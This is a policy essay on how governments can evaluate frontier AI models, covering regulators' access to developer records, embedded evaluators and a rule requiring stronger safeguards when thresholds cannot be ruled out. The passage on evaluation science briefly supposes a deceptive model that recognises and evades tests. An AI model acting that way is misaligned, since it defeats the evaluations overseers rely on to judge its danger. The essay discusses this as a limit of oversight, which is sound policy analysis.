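States can acquire technical expertise, though it takes time. Britain hired specialists, TC260 brought in company engineers, and the EU used outside experts for its code of practice. Anthropic plans to spend at least $200 million a year on evaluation, about 20 times what Congress allowed the American institute, now CAISI, in 2024. If CAISI's budget were still that small, its lack of staff would reflect Congress's priorities more than any limit on what a government can learn.

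Lack of access holds states back more than a shortage of engineers, because hiring engineers does not give a state access to a company's training records. States must get that access by agreement or by law. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers to demand information and models, and Illinois will let auditors see unredacted documents. A legislature could go further and require developers to admit embedded evaluators, who would send a regulator the evidence that is too sensitive to publish. The people drafting standards would need to see at least a summary of that evidence, or the knowledge would stay with the inspectors.

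The science of evaluation is immature, which limits everyone, including Anthropic. Governments can pay for research, and better access would help the researchers, but no law can guarantee that they will find a test that a deceptive model cannot recognise. Developers still have the best chance of noticing that a test has stopped working, since they see each new model first.

A law could, however, require a developer to apply stronger safeguards whenever neither the company nor an independent evaluator can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Such a rule would sometimes delay safe models and would give developers a reason to set their thresholds higher, but a regulator could apply it without knowing exactly how dangerous a model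 is. It would have covered Anthropic's July 2026 models, because METR found it plausible that they had crossed a threshold but could not establish that they had.
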